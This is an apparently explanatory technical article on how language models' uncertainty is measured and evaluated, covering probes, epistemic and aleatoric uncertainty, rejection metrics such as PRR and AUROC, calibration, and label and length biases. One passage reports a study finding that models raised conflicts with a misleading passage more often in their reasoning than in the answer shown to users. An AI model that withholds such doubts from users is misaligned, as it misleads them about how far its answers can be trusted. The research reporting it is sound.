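# How language models represent their own uncertainty and how that uncertainty is evaluated

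## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

A large language model generates text one word at a time, using the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word and then choosing one. This procedure doesn't mark which answers are guesses, so a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. Uncertainty quantification tries to tell them apart by giving each answer an uncertainty score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. The methods use only the model itself, drawing on the probabilities it computes, the agreement among several of its answers, or the intermediate values it computes along the way.

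Facts that change make good test cases, and *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) takes one from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final has learned the old fact. A user then puts the short passage "Spain defeated Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final" into the prompt, asks who the world champions are, and wants the answer from the passage. The right answer is Spain, but the model may well answer Argentina, and a user who doesn't reread the passage will have no reason to suspect an error.

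### From a prompt to the next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In a model with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), each vector has a few thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. A token's vector at a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer.

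Each layer adds two things to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and its attention weights fix how much comes from each of them. A feed-forward network then works on each token's state separately. For layer $\ell$:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the parts of the model pass information to each other only through this running sum. For the model to use the passage about the final, attention has to carry the information that Spain won into the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because the model produces its answer from that state.

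The last step turns that hidden state into probabilities. A matrix $W$ with one row per token in the vocabulary gives every token a score, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total (leaving out a rescaling of the hidden state just before):

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(L)})$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Suppose "Spain" scores 2 points higher than "Argentina" and no other token matters. The odds are then $e^2$ to 1, so Spain gets about 88% and Argentina 12%. The model appends the token it chooses, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling), and runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

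Researchers can also apply the output step to the hidden state of a middle layer to see which answer scores higher at that point. Fouilhé and colleagues did this on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using prompts that asserted a false capital city and then asked for the capital. A clear gap between the scores of the memorised and the asserted capital appeared only in the second half of the network.

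### Directions, probes and the linear representation hypothesis

A single entry of a hidden state $h$ may not mean anything on its own, so researchers look for a *direction*, a fixed vector $v$ in the space of hidden states along which some property of the text or of the model's behaviour varies. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the hidden state extends along $v$. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vector along which the hidden state extends further when the model produces toxic text. A *probe* is a small function, often just $w \cdot h + b$, that a researcher fits on labelled examples to predict a property from hidden states or attention weights, without changing the model.

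Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a direction and a linear probe are different mathematical objects, though they are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as arrays of the same length. If every hidden state $h$ is rewritten in new coordinates as $h' = Ah$, a direction $v$ becomes $Av$, because it is a displacement between hidden states, but a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same reading. So in practice, the best probe for a property may not point in the direction the hidden state moves when the property changes, because the probe also has to cancel out whatever else varies at the same time.

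The usual explanation for why simple linear tools work is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode meaningful features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, and a weak form, which covers only some. The strong form faces counterexamples, such as the circle on which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week. Yao and colleagues would reply that a circle lies in a plane, which is still a linear object even though no single direction captures it. The weak form can't be refuted, because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be counted as one the hypothesis doesn't cover.

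Lee and colleagues want every claim of this kind to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. A feature $f$ is then linearly represented at layer $\ell$ over inputs $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if some matrix $W_f$ and offset $b$ keep the average error of a linear reading within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(W_f h^{(\ell)}(x)+b,\; f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

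A linear probe can miss information that a network represents linearly if researchers train the probe on the wrong description of that information. In a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for "black stone or white stone" were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Linear probes on the same network reached 99% for "my stone or your stone", a description the researchers had not thought of at first.

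The choice of layer also matters. The mathematical arguments for linearity concern the last layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this. For example, Lee and colleagues cite a study of truthfulness, hallucination and other properties that got its best results at layer 15 of 28.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. To test whether the model uses that information to produce its answer, researchers have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes to match. An error detector doesn't need this test because it only has to predict mistakes, but an explanation of why the model went wrong does.

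### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge or ability, and more data or a better model would reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English working in a language with few written resources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the question or from language itself. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The date depends on the country, which the question doesn't specify, so even a model that knew every release date would have to spread its probability over several dates. A model also has to divide its next-token probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10". We therefore can't tell from a flat next-token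 distribution whether the model lacks knowledge or has several good ways to continue.

The textbook method for separating the two kinds imagines many versions of the model, with weights $\theta$ drawn from all those that fit the training data:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x,\theta]\big] + I[y;\theta \mid x]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution over answers $y$ is. The average entropy within a single version counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information $I$, which measures how much the versions disagree, counts as epistemic. Suppose the data leave two equally likely versions, one assigning probability 1 to yes and the other assigning probability 1 to no. Each has zero entropy but their mixture has one bit, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic and it is as large as a yes-or-no question allows. Kirchhof and colleagues observe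 that a rival school measures epistemic uncertainty by how many candidate models remain. On that view, the same situation has almost no epistemic uncertainty because only two models remain.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what information is available. A chatbot can remove the seemingly irreducible uncertainty in the Harry Potter question by asking which country the user has in mind. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, the standard case of pure chance, which becomes partly predictable to anyone who knows the coin's exact physical state. The two kinds are also hard to estimate separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments across a range of methods in which the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

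The textbook formula is mostly impractical for large language models because it requires a distribution over billions of weights. Bakman and colleagues instead use a working definition in which epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of the knowledge or ability needed to answer a given question about a given passage correctly and reliably. This definition doesn't resolve the philosophical difficulty, but it identifies the part of uncertainty that an error detector is meant to measure.

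### Why a score needs right and wrong answers

Liang and colleagues advise against the common practice of using "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. They use "uncertainty" for the spread of the model's predictive state, meaning the range of continuations it leaves open, and "confidence" for the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A model is calibrated if these estimates match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. A score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives every right answer 60% and every wrong one 55%.

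A model's sampled answers can be wrong even when there is no spread among them. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question to which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, gave the same wrong answer in every sample. The agreement suggested certainty, but the model's hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

A model's uncertainty has no ground truth, so evaluators usually test uncertainty scores against *correctness labels*, which mark answers as right or wrong. They let the model answer a set of questions, label the answers, and check whether the wrong ones received higher scores. A rejection metric, such as the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when one discards the most uncertain answers first.

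Correctness labels are an imperfect stand-in for uncertainty. If a model guesses and happens to be right, its answer is labelled correct, and a score that correctly registered the guess counts as mistaken. A spread over several valid release dates is real uncertainty, yet any of those dates may be marked correct. The labels also depend on how evaluators judge correctness. Some require an exact match with a reference answer, while others accept the same meaning in different words. Bakman and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the model's answer given the question, the passage and the reference. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave this choice implicit and then compare results obtained under different notions of correctness.

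### Answering from memory and answering from a passage

In *closed-book* question answering, the model gets only the question and must rely on its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. In *contextual* question answering, it also gets a passage, from the user or a search system, and is supposed to answer from that. According to Bakman and colleagues, most methods of uncertainty quantification were developed for closed-book questions, where wrong answers come mainly from missing or faulty parametric knowledge, whereas adding a passage introduces other sources of error.

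One of them is the conflict in the football example, and such conflicts are common. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared models' closed-book answers with the passages in standard datasets. Llama2-7B's answers conflicted with the passages on 82% of questions about news articles (NewsQA) and 33% of trivia questions (TriviaQA). For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the figures were 78% and 15%. These models are old, but newer models' training data also lacks any news from after their training ends.

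*Task Matters* (2025) found that models told to ignore their own beliefs and use only the passage still did worse when it contradicted what they had learned. Models' reliance on memory is also not stable enough to correct for. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tend to rely on memory more, but rephrasing the question changed Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. They also found that measures of reliance on the passage can mislead. Small models seemed to follow false statements about who wrote a book very closely, but the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could not name the author even without the false statement, so they had no memorised answer to conflict with it.

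Sometimes the passage is wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues use prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", a claim most users would want the model to resist. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4, passages arguing for wrong answers to questions the models reliably answered correctly without a passage. On all but one of the datasets, the models mostly gave the passage's answer, and only about a third of all responses included any mention of a conflict. For Gemini and two open-weight models, the conflict appeared noticeably more often in the reasoning than in the justification given to the user, so someone who reads only the final text would miss some of these doubts.

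The text of an answer also doesn't show why the model made a mistake. A model that wrongly answers "Argentina" may have ignored the passage and answered from memory. It may also have used the passage but confused who beat whom, since both names are in it, or worked out the right answer and given another. Bakman and colleagues propose estimating epistemic uncertainty from inside the model, as the gap along a few meaningful directions between its hidden state and the one it would have under the best possible prompt.

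## Scoring an uncertainty estimate by rejecting answers

To compute a rejection metric, evaluators sort the labelled answers by uncertainty score and reject them one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. If the score is good, the early rejections are mostly wrong answers, and the average quality of the remaining answers rises. If the score is unrelated to correctness, evaluators reject right and wrong answers in proportion to their numbers, so the average quality stays the same.

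Take ten answers, four of them wrong, and suppose a score puts them in this order, from most to least uncertain: wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, right, right, right, wrong. Three of the wrong answers are at the top, where they belong. The fourth is at the very bottom, a confident error. Plotting the quality of the remaining answers against the number rejected gives a *rejection curve*:

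| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rest, this score | 60% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 83% | 80% | 75% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the rest, perfect order | 60% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest, random order (on average) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

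The perfect order, which rejects every wrong answer before any right one, produces the *oracle* curve. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) places the score's curve between the random one and the oracle, using the areas $A$ under the three curves:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect order gets a ratio of 1, and a random order gets 0 on average. The ratio can be negative when a score tends to assign higher uncertainty to right answers than to wrong ones.

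### Three quantities under one name

Papers use the name PRR for at least three quantities, which can be called replacement PRR, retention PRR and half-curve PRR. They differ in what happens to the rejected answers and in how much of the curve is included in the calculation.

Malinin and Gales (2020) used replacement PRR on translation and speech-recognition systems in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. They assume that a human supplies the correct output whenever the system's output is rejected. The curve shows the error rate over the whole set, including the corrected answers, so random rejection lowers the error in a straight line to zero. In the example, adding up the wrong answers still present after 0 to 9 rejections gives 16 for the score, 22 for random rejection, and 10 for the oracle. Because lower error is better, the order of each subtraction is reversed,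 giving (22 − 16) / (22 − 10) = 0.50.

The random curve is included because replacing answers improves results even when they are chosen at random. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) had the language model Qwen3-80B carry out simulated household tasks and pass some of its decisions to the stronger GPT-5.2. Alone, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68% of episodes. Passing on randomly chosen decisions raised that to 77%, and passing on the most uncertain ones raised it to 81%. More than two thirds of the total improvement therefore came from letting the stronger model make some of the decisions, and the rest came from using uncertainty to choose which ones.

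Retention PRR drops rejected answers without correcting them, so its curve shows the average quality of the answers that remain, as in the table above. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) describes PRR this way. Adding up the accuracies after 0 to 9 rejections gives 6.42 for the score, 6.00 for random order and 8.87 for the oracle, so the ratio is (6.42 − 6.00) / (8.87 − 6.00), or about 0.15.

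Half-curve PRR uses the same curve but stops once half the answers are rejected. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, stop there because rejecting more than half of a model's answers is rarely practical. Piatrashyn and colleagues do so because heavy rejection can artificially inflate the quality figures. Adding up the curve's values from 0 to 5 rejections gives 4.51 for the score, 3.60 for random order and 4.87 for the oracle, for a ratio of 0.71.

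So the same ten answers in the same order get 0.50, 0.15 or 0.71. Almost all of the difference comes from the one confident error. A wrong answer in position $p$ of $n$, counting from the most uncertain, is still in the set after 0, 1, …, $p-1$ rejections. Under replacement PRR it adds $1/n$ to the error each time. Under retention PRR it adds one divided by the number of answers left, which grows as the set shrinks:

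$$\text{cost}_{\text{replacement}}(p) = \frac{p}{n}, \qquad \text{cost}_{\text{retention}}(p) = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-p+1}$$

With ten answers, an error in the most uncertain position adds 0.1 to the sum of error rates under both replacement PRR and retention PRR. An error in the least uncertain position adds 1.0 under replacement PRR but 2.93 under retention PRR, because it makes up half of the remaining answers when two are left and all of them when one is left. Half-curve PRR stops the sum after six terms, so every error from the sixth position down adds the same 0.85, whether the model was moderately or completely sure of the answer.

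The example exaggerates the effect because it has only ten answers. Its order is perfect except for one misplaced wrong answer, and the same mistake among a thousand answers, 400 of them wrong, would only lower retention PRR from 1 to about 0.98. But a real test set can contain many confident errors, and then the choice of version can change which score does better. Suppose a second score rejects the ten answers in the order wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, right. It has no confident errors, but it rejects two right answers before three of the wrong ones.

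| | Score with one confident error | Score with two wasted rejections |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Replacement PRR | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Retention PRR | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Half-curve PRR | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Either ranking of the two scores can be right, depending on how many answers the user is willing to reject. After three rejections, accuracy on the remaining answers is 86% under the score with the confident error and 57% under the other. After six, it is 75% and 100%, respectively. A PRR figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states which curve it used and where the curve stopped.

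### How PRR relates to AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. In the example, we can compute it by counting pairs, without drawing a curve. The four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. Each of the three wrong answers at the top has a higher uncertainty score than all six right ones, which gives 18 pairs. The confident error has a higher score than none of them, so the AUROC is 18 / 24 = 0.75.

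For right-or-wrong labels, replacement PRR is just AUROC on a different scale. Let $m$ of the $n$ answers be wrong, in positions $p_1 < \dots < p_m$. Each wrong answer appears in the sum $p_i$ times, so the total for the score is $\sum p_i$. A random order gives $m(n+1)/2$ on average, and the oracle gives $1 + 2 + \dots + m = m(m+1)/2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{PRR}_{\text{replacement}} = \frac{m(n+1)/2 - \sum p_i}{m(n-m)/2}$$

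For AUROC, count the pairs that the score gets the wrong way round. The wrong answer in position $p_i$ has $i-1$ other wrong answers above it and hence $p_i - i$ right ones, so the number of misordered pairs is $\sum p_i - m(m+1)/2$, out of $m(n-m)$ pairs in all. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives AUROC, and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{PRR}_{\text{replacement}} = 2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1$$

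In the example, 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.50. When answers are labeled only right or wrong, each figure can be calculated from the other, so reporting the second adds no information.

The identity also explains why the metric doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong, a property Malinin and Gales wanted. The area under the precision-recall curve, a common alternative, does depend on the error rate, because a random score gets an area equal to that rate. In their test of error detection on single tokens, the best measure reached an area of 36% on clean audiobook speech, where 3.8% of the tokens were wrong, and 75% on recordings of meetings, where 41% were wrong. The lower area therefore doesn't show that the measure was worse at detecting errors in the audiobooks.

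Unlike AUROC and replacement PRR, retention PRR and half-curve PRR depend on the model's accuracy. If each right answer in the original example is replaced with two in the same place, the error rate falls from 40% to 25%. AUROC stays at 0.75 and replacement PRR at 0.50, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs doesn't change, but retention PRR falls from 0.15 to 0.07 and half-curve PRR from 0.71 to 0.68. Normalising PRR fixes the ends of its scale at 0 and 1, but the values in between can still change with accuracy. This limits the resilience to imbalance between right and wrong labels that Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues attribute to normalisation and give as one reason for preferring PRR.

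Published results also show that half-curve PRR can't be worked out from AUROC. Piatrashyn and colleagues report both measures for 2,411 steps that Qwen3-80B took in the household tasks. The average entropy of the tokens in the model's chosen action had a half-curve PRR of 0.424 and an AUROC of 0.710, which corresponds to a replacement PRR of 0.42. The probability of the reasoning text before the action had a half-curve PRR of only 0.279, although its AUROC of 0.682 corresponds to a replacement PRR of 0.36.

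PRR has a clearer advantage when quality comes in degrees. Vazhentsev and colleagues compute it from continuous quality ratings for translations, summaries and most of their question-answering sets, so failing to reject a terrible answer lowers the score more than failing to reject a mediocre one. AUROC needs two classes, so to compute it they first split the ratings at a threshold. The PRR and AUROC results therefore use different labels, and this difference alone could make a method do well on one and badly on the other.

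When answer quality is graded, the oracle curve is worth checking as well, because PRR divides by the distance between the oracle and random rejection and so hides how large that distance is. In Malinin and Gales's speech-recognition data, between 55 and 75% of the utterances had almost no errors and a few had very many, so rejecting a small number of utterances could improve the average greatly. Translation quality was spread much more evenly, and even a perfect order of rejection was not much better than a random one. A PRR of 0.5 on the translations therefore means that the uncertainty score achieved half of a small possible gain.

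### Risk, coverage and calibration

Many papers draw the retention curve the other way round, plotting the error rate among the remaining answers (the *risk*) against the share of answers that remain (the *coverage*). They report the area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better. In the ten-answer example, averaging the risk after 0 to 9 rejections gives 0.36 for the score with the confident error and 0.21 for the one with two wasted rejections. Random order gives 0.40 and the oracle 0.11. Retention PRR rescales AURC so that random order gets 0 and the oracle gets 1. For the score with the confident error, it is (0.40 − 0.36) / (0.40 − 0.11), or 0.15 when calculated from unrounded values.

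Without the rescaling, AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty score. A model that is wrong on 5% of questions gets an AURC of about 0.05 with a random uncertainty score, far better than the 0.21 in the example. This is reasonable for someone choosing a whole system, who cares about the errors that get through and not whether accuracy or the uncertainty score keeps them low, but it is misleading for someone comparing uncertainty scores across models.

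None of these metrics looks at the values of the scores. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, leaves the order intact and therefore AUROC, AURC and every version of PRR as well. Calibration is about the values. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by the model's stated probability of being right, and compares that probability with the share that really were right:

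$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average stated probability}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Liang and colleagues point out that a score can have no calibration error and still be useless for finding mistakes. If all ten answers in the example get a probability of 60%, the ECE is zero, since 60% of them are right, but the score provides no reason to reject one answer before another.

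The earlier score that gives every right answer 60% and every wrong one 55% is the opposite case. With six right and four wrong answers, its AUROC and all three versions of PRR equal 1, but its ECE depends heavily on the bins. If 55% and 60% go into separate bins, the ECE is high, at 0.46. If they share a bin, it is 0.02, because the average stated probability of 58% is close to the overall accuracy of 60%. The Brier score needs no bins and reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The constant score has a Brier score of 0.24, and the perfectly ranked one has 0.22.

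Liang and colleagues complain that papers often present ranking results as evidence of calibration. Many uncertainty scores aren't probabilities. An entropy of 1.7, for example, doesn't indicate how often the answer is right, so researchers would have to use labelled data to convert such scores into probabilities before computing ECE.

### From a ranking to a decision

Ranking metrics summarise performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed system needs a single one. Developers normally choose the threshold that catches, say, 80% of the wrong answers in a labelled calibration set, and hope that it catches 80% in deployment. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues measured how far the share caught on new questions differs from the target. For each target share $r^*$ between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.001, they set the threshold on 500 calibration questions, measured the share $r$ of wrong answers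 it caught among 1,000 test questions, and averaged the difference $|r^* - r|$ over all targets.

Researchers tested 19 uncertainty scores on Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, setting each score's threshold to reject a target share of the wrong answers. When they set the threshold using other questions from the same trivia dataset, 17 of the 19 scores missed the target by less than 0.05 on average. When they set it using school mathematics problems, 15 of the 19 missed by more than 0.10, and the worst missed by nearly 0.30. A developer who wanted to reject 80% of wrong answers with the worst score might reject only half of them, or might reject nearly all of them along with many right answers. AUROC and PRR are the same for both thresholds because the test answers and their scores are the same. A score can have an excellent AUROC within each dataset and still be systematically higher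 on one kind of question than on another.

Piatrashyn and colleagues avoid part of the problem by setting a budget instead of an error target. They choose the threshold that sends about five decisions per episode to the stronger model, and choosing it this way requires no correctness labels. However, they set the threshold using episodes that the small model played alone, and once the stronger model steps in, the later situations and their uncertainty scores change. The resulting error was small in their experiments. Their setting also shows why the choice of curve matters. A stronger model takes over the rejected decisions, which resembles replacement more than retention, but they report the half-curve version of PRR.

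### Labels that depend on wording

Mistakes in the correctness labels distort all these figures. Suppose the tenth answer in the example, the confident error, was "the Spanish team" where the reference answer was "Spain", and the evaluators marked it wrong because they required an exact match. Once they correct that one label, the order becomes perfect without any change to the uncertainty scores. Replacement PRR rises from 0.50 to 1, retention PRR from 0.15 to 1, and half-curve PRR from 0.71 to 1.

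Malinin and Gales suspected something like this in their own results. Rejection by uncertainty worked better for speech recognition than for translation. Their best measure had a PRR of 66 to 72% on audiobooks, compared with 39 to 46% on translation. Speech has one correct transcript, but a sentence has many good translations, and they rated translations with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases shared with a reference translation. If the model confidently produces an excellent translation in different words, BLEU rates it poorly, and it counts as an error that the uncertainty measure failed to flag. They considered human ratings a better but more expensive test.

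Liang and colleagues point out that labels based on wording also put some scores at a disadvantage. An uncertainty score that depends only on an answer's meaning must be the same for "Spain" and "the Spanish team", so it can't predict a label that marks one right and the other wrong. A score computed from the probabilities of the exact words could predict such a label, and might therefore do better in a comparison for a reason unrelated to detecting errors.

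Judge models, the usual way of comparing meaning, make mistakes of their own. If those mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, their effect is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the share of "wrong" verdicts that are correct and $b$ the share of "right" verdicts that are correct. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a + b - 1)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

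If one in ten answers marked correct is actually wrong, and one in ten marked wrong is actually correct, a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.70. These errors shrink every score's margin above 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change which score is best.

Grading mistakes are more dangerous when they correlate with the uncertainty score, because they can then favour one method over another. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined Llama-3.1 8B's answers to questions designed to attract false beliefs and found that most of the low-uncertainty errors were common misconceptions. A judge model that shared a misconception and had no reference answer would mark such an error as correct, so the evaluation would leave out the very errors that the uncertainty score failed to flag. Evaluators usually give the judge a reference answer, which should help. The household tasks had no reference answers for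 individual steps, so Piatrashyn and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.2's opinion of whether each step made sense.

### Answer length

The length of an answer can affect both its uncertainty score and its label. The simplest score is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. None of these terms is negative, so the score never falls as the answer gets longer. Suppose one model answers the football question with "Spain" and another with "The world champions are Spain, who beat Argentina in the final", and each word is one token with a probability of 0.9. The one-word answer has a probability of 0.9 and a score of 0.11. The eleven-word answer has a probability of 0.31 and a score of 1.16, even though both models gave each word the same probability.

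Exact match with the reference "Spain" labels the long answer wrong, although both answers are correct. Because the long answer also has the higher uncertainty score, the score appears to have detected an error. Labels based on word overlap can have a milder version of the same effect, since most of the words in the long answer don't occur in the reference. Across a dataset, a score could therefore get a respectable AUROC just by measuring length.

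Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes the difference here, and both answers get 0.11. Malinin and Gales normalise all their measures this way because distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than those over short ones. They warn of a similar bias in measures that compare the outputs of several models word by word. Longer outputs have more chances to differ in wording, so they probably look more uncertain even when the models agree on the content.

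Length can also be a useful signal of uncertainty. In the household tasks, Piatrashyn and colleagues computed both the sum and the average of the negative log-probabilities over the model's reasoning text. The two differ only in the division by length, and the sum did better, with a half-curve PRR of 0.279 against 0.193. The judge in that experiment assessed whether a step made sense, not how many words it shared with a reference, so a plausible explanation is that the model reasons at greater length when it is stuck. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging the logarithms of their confidence values worked best overall, but summing them was much better on a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

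A simple control would separate the two cases better than a general rule. Evaluators can use the number of tokens as an uncertainty score and compute its AUROC or PRR under the same labels. If length scores nearly as well as the method they are testing, they should repeat the comparison among answers of similar length, or with labels that don't depend on wording.

### What papers test

Of the 159 papers Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of those, more than half, report only ranking metrics. Those 81 papers therefore offer no direct evidence on whether the scores work as probabilities or how well a fixed threshold performs. Ranking is a sensible place to start, because no threshold works well on a score that can't rank answers, but users of a score need the other evidence too.

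Only 11 of the papers test whether an uncertainty score can identify answers that are grounded in the supplied text. Three test whether it can identify questions that lack a single valid answer, and six compare different signals of the same model's uncertainty. (Some papers appear in more than one group.) The small number of grounding tests matters for contextual question answering. Liang and colleagues also argue that most of the methods tested are meant to detect whether the model used the passage, but the labels record only whether the passage supports the answer. If a newer model learned in training that Spain won the 2026 final, it can answer "Spain" without using the passage, and the answer will still be labeled as grounded.

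## Estimating uncertainty from what the model outputs

The simplest uncertainty scores use only the text of a model's answers and the probabilities of the tokens in them. Some need only the text, so they also work for commercial models whose developers don't reveal the probabilities.

### Token probabilities

*Perplexity* summarises how probable the tokens of an answer were. For an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, which includes the passage if there is one,

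$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer's perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whatever its length. Bakman and colleagues leave out the exponential and use the average negative log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order.

*Entropy* describes the whole distribution and not just the answer that came out of it. When "Spain" has a probability of 88% and "Argentina" 12%, the entropy is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) whichever word the model outputs. The negative log-probability, by contrast, is 0.13 for "Spain" and 2.12 for "Argentina". Nobody can list every possible answer of more than a few words, so Malinin and Gales estimate the entropy from $B$ sampled answers $s_b$, each with $N_b$ tokens:

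$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{1}{N_b}\ln p(s_b \mid x)$$

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) object in *CoCoA* that the user receives only one answer, while this average includes the uncertainty of all the others. They find that the average often does worse than the score of the single answer.

Perplexity also gives every token the same weight. In "Mars is known as the Red Planet", given in reply to a question about which planet has that name, only "Mars" tells the user anything new. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, split the weight in two. Half is equal for all tokens and half depends on an importance value $u_t$, with the importance values adding up to 1:

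$$\mathrm{MARS}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{2N} + \frac{u_t}{2}$$

To find the importance values, the method removes one phrase at a time and uses a small grading model to estimate whether the shortened answer still agrees with the full one. A softmax with a temperature of 0.01 then sharpens the differences so much that one phrase usually gets nearly all the importance. A phrase whose removal lowers the grade by 0.05 more than another's gets $e^5$, or about 150, times as much importance.

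Suppose a model answers "The champions are Spain", with a probability of 0.4 for "Spain" and 0.9 for each of the other three words. The average negative log-probability is 0.31. It would also be 0.31 if the probabilities of "The" and "Spain" were swapped, although uncertainty about "The" only concerns how to begin the sentence. MARS also considers how important each word is to the answer. If all the importance is assigned to "Spain", it gives 0.61 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

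Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, follow a similar idea in their score, SAR. They delete each token in turn, measure how much the meaning changes with a sentence-similarity model, and weight the token's negative log-probability accordingly. On OPT-13b's answers to questions about conversations, most tokens had little effect on the meaning, yet together they accounted for most of the uncertainty. SAR also reweights whole answers. It samples several and raises the probability of each one by the probabilities of the others, in proportion to their similarity $g$ (with a constant $\tau$ that sets the size of the effect):

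$$-\ln\Big(p(s_j \mid x) + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k \neq j} g(s_j, s_k)\, p(s_k \mid x)\Big)$$

The second step, reweighting answers, produced nearly all of the improvement. With five samples per question, on four chat models of 13 to 33 billion parameters, plain entropy without length normalisation had an average AUROC of 0.675. Reweighting tokens alone raised it to 0.678, reweighting answers alone raised it to 0.727, and doing both raised it to 0.724. Duan and colleagues labelled answers by word overlap with the reference, so wording and length may have affected these figures, but the comparison suggests that agreement among answers is the more useful signal.

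### Agreement among sampled answers

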